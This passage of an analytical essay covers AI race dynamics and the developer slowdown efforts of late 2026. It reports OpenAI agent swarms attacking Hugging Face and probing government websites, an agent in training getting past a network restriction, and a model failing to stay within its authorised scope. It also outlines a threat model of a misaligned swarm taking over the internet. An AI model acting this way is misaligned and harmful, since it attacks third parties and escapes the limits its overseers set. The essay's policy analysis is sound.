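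Disagreement about the danger may matter more than the payoffs. At a 10% hazard rate, changing the payoffs alone would make the first firm prefer joint racing only if α − β more than doubled, from 0.1 to over 0.2. A company can estimate its profits from sales, but nobody has observed the hazard rate of general AI, and informed people's estimates of the danger differ by far more than a factor of two. Among the heads of AI companies, Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, while Sam Altman and Hassabis have said only that it is not zero, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*.

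The post's own model supports the same conclusion. How bad it is to lose the race doesn't change the probability of catastrophe at which mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, because a side that expects its rival to hold back does not fear losing. It does change how sure a side must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. If winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9, and the probability of catastrophe is 20%, a side should hold back if it is at least 44% sure that the other will. If losing is worth −3, it has to be at least 62% sure.

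The scientists who built the atomic bomb similarly disagreed about whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that Hans Bethe was convinced it could not, while Enrico Fermi joked that the chance was about 10%. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would accept a risk of up to about three in a million, and the calculated risk was slightly lower. Polborn considers such precision a fantasy, because the real risk was that the physicists had chosen the wrong model. An early hydrogen bomb was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated, because they had misjudged one of the ingredients.

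But differences in what companies want can cause the same harm even when they agree about the risk. In Polborn's model, players with the same beliefs choose how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology. The danger depends on the least restricted version, and looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restriction, and which levels can last depends on the player that values winning most.

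Suppose two players compete, and 1% more capability improves a player's odds of winning by 4%. If both value winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, they can settle only where loosening the restrictions by another 1% would cut the chance of survival by at least 0.1%. If one of them values winning as much as avoiding a catastrophe, that figure rises to 0.7%, so they settle at a more dangerous level. The careful player accepts this level because it would lose the contest if it tightened the restrictions on its own technology, and no one would be safer.

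A company's beliefs about the danger are also hard to separate from its payoffs in practice. One that profits from speed has a motive to believe the danger is small, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is sincere. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, and that racing encourages secrecy, which makes the risks harder to debate in public.

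The inspections that both papers by Fudenberg and Koh consider would show what a rival is building, but they would not help if the rival sincerely thinks there is little to fear. Shared tests of how dangerous the models are might change its mind. Otherwise it would need another incentive to pace. In the example, the firm that puts the hazard rate at 3% would pace only if racing brought a penalty worth at least 2.5 years of its current profit.

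## July to December 2026: the attempt to slow down

In January 2026 Hassabis and Amodei both said they would favour slowing down if all their rivals did the same. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each held back part of their work without an agreement that their rivals would do so too, while Google had continued to release new models. This is the closest thing so far to a test of the claim that competition prevents restraint, although the companies ran it themselves and reported most of the results.

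### From the July attack to the White House accord

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and other developers, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents. On 28 July AI company employees published an open letter about pacing AI development so that safety work could keep up.

OpenAI slowed down first. On 18 August, according to Axios, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI said it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It released GPT-6 Astra six days later, so the pause evidently did not delay that model for long.

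On 12 September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation. He also feared that within six to 12 months a swarm as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

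He thought the 2023 pause letter had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks. Researchers could learn a great deal from current models. He believed an extra year or two of this research, before models reached critical capability levels, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

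Under his plan, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access.

Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also expressed support. Governments were less welcoming. Donald Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's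 state-run Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance.

Later in September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got past a network restriction on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

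The next day Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Gan expects that it will not slow the race.

### Two proposals on 30 November

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's partisan article *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and its chief executive published a second essay eleven days later.

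In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he said developers had to slow down enough to get through the coming period safely. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough by January.

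Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It also began testing a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Amodei said the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

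Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law covering only frontier developers, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out:

- Developers would assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release.
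- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop models that pass a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. It argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. On that view, an alignment method would not be enough even if every company adopted it and used it for good purposes. OpenAI therefore wants to limit how intelligent AI can become relative to people, and to raise the limits as safety techniques and human capabilities improve.

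| | Amodei's proposal | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | Congress and a qualified agency | Developers, through shared standards |
| Condition for passing a threshold | Matching improvement in safety and security | Sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor models |
| Wait before a model helps build its successors | 60 to 90 days | None proposed |
| Who checks | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not specified |
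| What happens after a breach | Regulators can block training, use or release | Not specified |

OpenAI would base the thresholds on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. A model that gives the correct next word an average probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower scores. The average is geometric, so probabilities of 1/2 and 1/32 for two successive words also give a perplexity of 8.

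Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because their models split text into pieces of different sizes. If one model reads a word as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1/16, and another reads it as two pieces and gives each a probability of 1/4, they predict the word equally well. But the first has a perplexity of 16 and the second has a perplexity of 4. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged this difficulty. He also said that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a developer could make its AI much more capable without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone.

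Neither company proposed a ban. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may make it more receptive to both the bill and Amodei's principles, although Trump could still veto either.

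### What restraint cost

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be nearly half of it. But Anthropic's smaller research projects continued, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time.

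Both companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before his second. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, according to thezvi's *AI #197*, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra left it without a new version for about two months at most. OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost" but has not given a figure.

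It is too early to know whether Anthropic will lose customers by starting pretraining in January instead of November. The model would not have been on sale in December anyway, so any loss of business will come in 2027.

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October disclosed that the company had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect it from theft, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to the business, along with a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. People who bought shares in November could have known about the delay, and they still paid more than the planned price range.

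The shares rose by about 5% on 30 November, but this is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay, which was already public. Index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. Amodei's essay also contained the good commercial news that Claude was helping Anthropic to replace outside software with its own, and Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

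These events disprove the claim that competition makes any restraint impossible, but they fit a weaker version of it. In the Oxford race model, a leader can give up some of its lead for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic, which Alberto considers well ahead of other developers, gave up weeks or months, but no developer has yet given up enough to fall clearly behind.

OpenAI's pauses are also weaker evidence of restraint than Anthropic's delay. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and probed government websites, and any developer would have commercial and legal reasons to fix such a problem. Anthropic says no incident of that kind forced its delay.

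Google's releases do not show that Hassabis was insincere. He had supported a pause that everyone would join, but no such pause existed. A model's release also shows little about whether a company has slowed the training of its successor, so outsiders can't tell whether Google changed its pace.

### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it starts. The prospectus gives some assurance, since a company that makes a false statement to investors risks legal action. But it does not show how long the delay lasted or whether Anthropic would have been ready to train in November.

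The 14-day rule is even harder to check. Anthropic decides which research counts as capability work and which counts as safety work, and much of it is both. For example, an engineer who uses a new model to find faults in a training process may improve both the alignment and the capability of the next model.

Embedded evaluators could read training logs and ask staff what they are using a model for. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has announced that it will allow them in some form. Thezvi argues that neither company gives the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both want to protect trade secrets. He also worries that the proposed risk reports could satisfy the letter of the rule while revealing little. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for complying with California's law and a separate policy of its own.

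The companies also have difficulty checking each other's safety practices. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. In the models by Fudenberg and Koh, companies can sustain a slower pace only if they can detect a breach quickly enough. OpenAI published its perplexity figures partly to create a shared measure, but Diario TI reports that they come from the company's internal code, so rivals cannot verify them.

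### How much time a waiting period would buy

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's rule in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI system, which is only slightly less capable.

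Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model makes research 25% faster than the one before. If researchers wait 60 days before using a new model, they do work in that time that would have taken 48 days with it, so the wait sets them back 12 days. A longer delay builds up only over successive models.

A straight line through the two results suggests that a 90-day wait would delay superintelligence by about six months. That is still much less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. A company might also avoid the wait by improving its models in smaller steps, since the rule would apply only to a much more capable model.

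The estimate depends on one contested model of AI progress. Amodei wants the wait for another purpose, to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next. He compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. Two months might be enough to find a serious fault that two days would not reveal, so the wait could make development safer even if it barely changed the date of superintelligence. For a longer delay, Amodei relies on his fifth principle, but he has not proposed values for the thresholds.

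Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but he now thinks slowing to 85 would be a fairer comparison. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

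### Why a developer might ask for a speed limit

Amodei and Altman may simply believe what they wrote. Anthropic delayed a training run before any law required it to, and Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His main example is the model Mythos, whose wider release Anthropic held back from February to June. But Anthropic chooses and describes these sacrifices itself. Thezvi thinks the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but not always.

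A common speed limit would also spare developers some very expensive competition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies split sales of 100 a year equally and each spends 40 on training to keep up with the other, leaving each a profit of 10. If both cut their spending to 20 and sales stay the same, each earns 30. Both would gain even if AI were perfectly safe. The market leader would gain more, because a slower race would preserve its position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it called for a slowdown.

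This motive does not explain everything in Amodei's proposal. A company that only wanted relief from competition would have little reason to delay its own training while Google continued. It would also be unlikely to ask for regulators who could block its models, or to insist that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should still be open to lawsuits when they comply with the rules. OpenAI's proposal gives more reason to suspect this motive, since it relies on standards agreed among developers and names nobody to enforce them.

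Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, fears that large companies would write the rules and shut out newcomers who cannot afford as many lawyers. If compliance cost $100 million a year, it would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in annual sales and 20% at one with $500 million.

Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which answers much of this objection. A newcomer would face the rules only after reaching the frontier, where it would already be spending far more than $100 million on computing power. The waiting period might even help challengers, because it would restrict the leaders' best models while followers caught up. Le Pogam's other criticism is harder to answer. He says Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Exempting small companies would not make those officials independent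 if they depended on the largest developers for staff and technical advice.

Some critics see the essays as marketing, because calling a technology dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Tech Trenches notes that the same delay was a risk to investors before the listing and a sign of leadership after it. But Anthropic probably would not have invented a delay for publicity and then listed it as a risk in a legal document. Publicity can also spread safety practices. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and the main evidence for it is his own account.

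The companies' motives matter most for voluntary promises, which an insincere developer can drop, and less for a law that outsiders write and enforce. Amodei says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Karpf mainly objects to letting the industry govern itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

### Competition law

The leading developers could not meet and agree to slow down without legal risk, because competition law treats some such agreements as cartels. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rivals promised each other to improve their products more slowly, customers would wait longer for better ones and could pay more. A court could see these rivals as much like the two companies that cut their spending to 20 in the example.

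A safety motive might not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding prevented unsafe work. The court held that competitors could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. It had also said, in a 1940 case about oil companies, that officials' tacit approval would not have made price-fixing legal. A voluntary accord signed at the White House would therefore be weak protection for a joint limit on the speed of development.

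Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could solve the problem by imposing the limit itself or by exempting a specific agreement from competition law. An exemption would have to be narrow, because companies allowed to discuss the speed of research might also discuss prices or customers.

Without a new law, each company can still slow down on its own, explain why, and ask Congress to regulate everyone. Developers can also agree on ways to test for dangerous capabilities with much less legal risk, because such standards need not restrict what anyone sells. But evaluators who inspected one company and told its rival how quickly it was progressing would be passing on commercially sensitive information. Publishing the same figures for everyone, as OpenAI did with perplexity, is usually safer,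 though it also shows foreign competitors how far the leaders have got.

### Whether to wait for China

A US law would leave Chinese developers free to continue at full speed. The case for acting anyway depends on how large the American lead is and how much Chinese companies rely on it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 behind if they could not follow American companies. Following them lets Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and avoid expensive mistakes.

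If American companies made only six months' worth of normal progress in the next year while Chinese companies kept up their full speed, a seven-month gap would shrink to one month. But Chinese progress would probably slow as the gap closed, because there would be less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but not necessarily eliminate it. Holding finished models back from the public for longer might even preserve the lead, since Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to learn from, but it would not slow the growth of capability.

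Amodei wants to protect the American lead with tighter controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. They could make a longer American slowdown possible, but they also give China a reason to distrust the offer. The Global Times has described Amodei's plan as an attempt to exclude China from AI governance. The United States and China did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

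If the United States waited for China's agreement before acting, China would have a veto and the race would continue during the talks. Acting alone may not give the United States enough time. Lifland thinks the necessary slowdown is much longer than the American lead, so a deal with China will probably be needed. He would have the United States pause AI research and development first, to gain time and show that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race whatever the terms, he would have American companies resume work as slowly as they could without losing the race.
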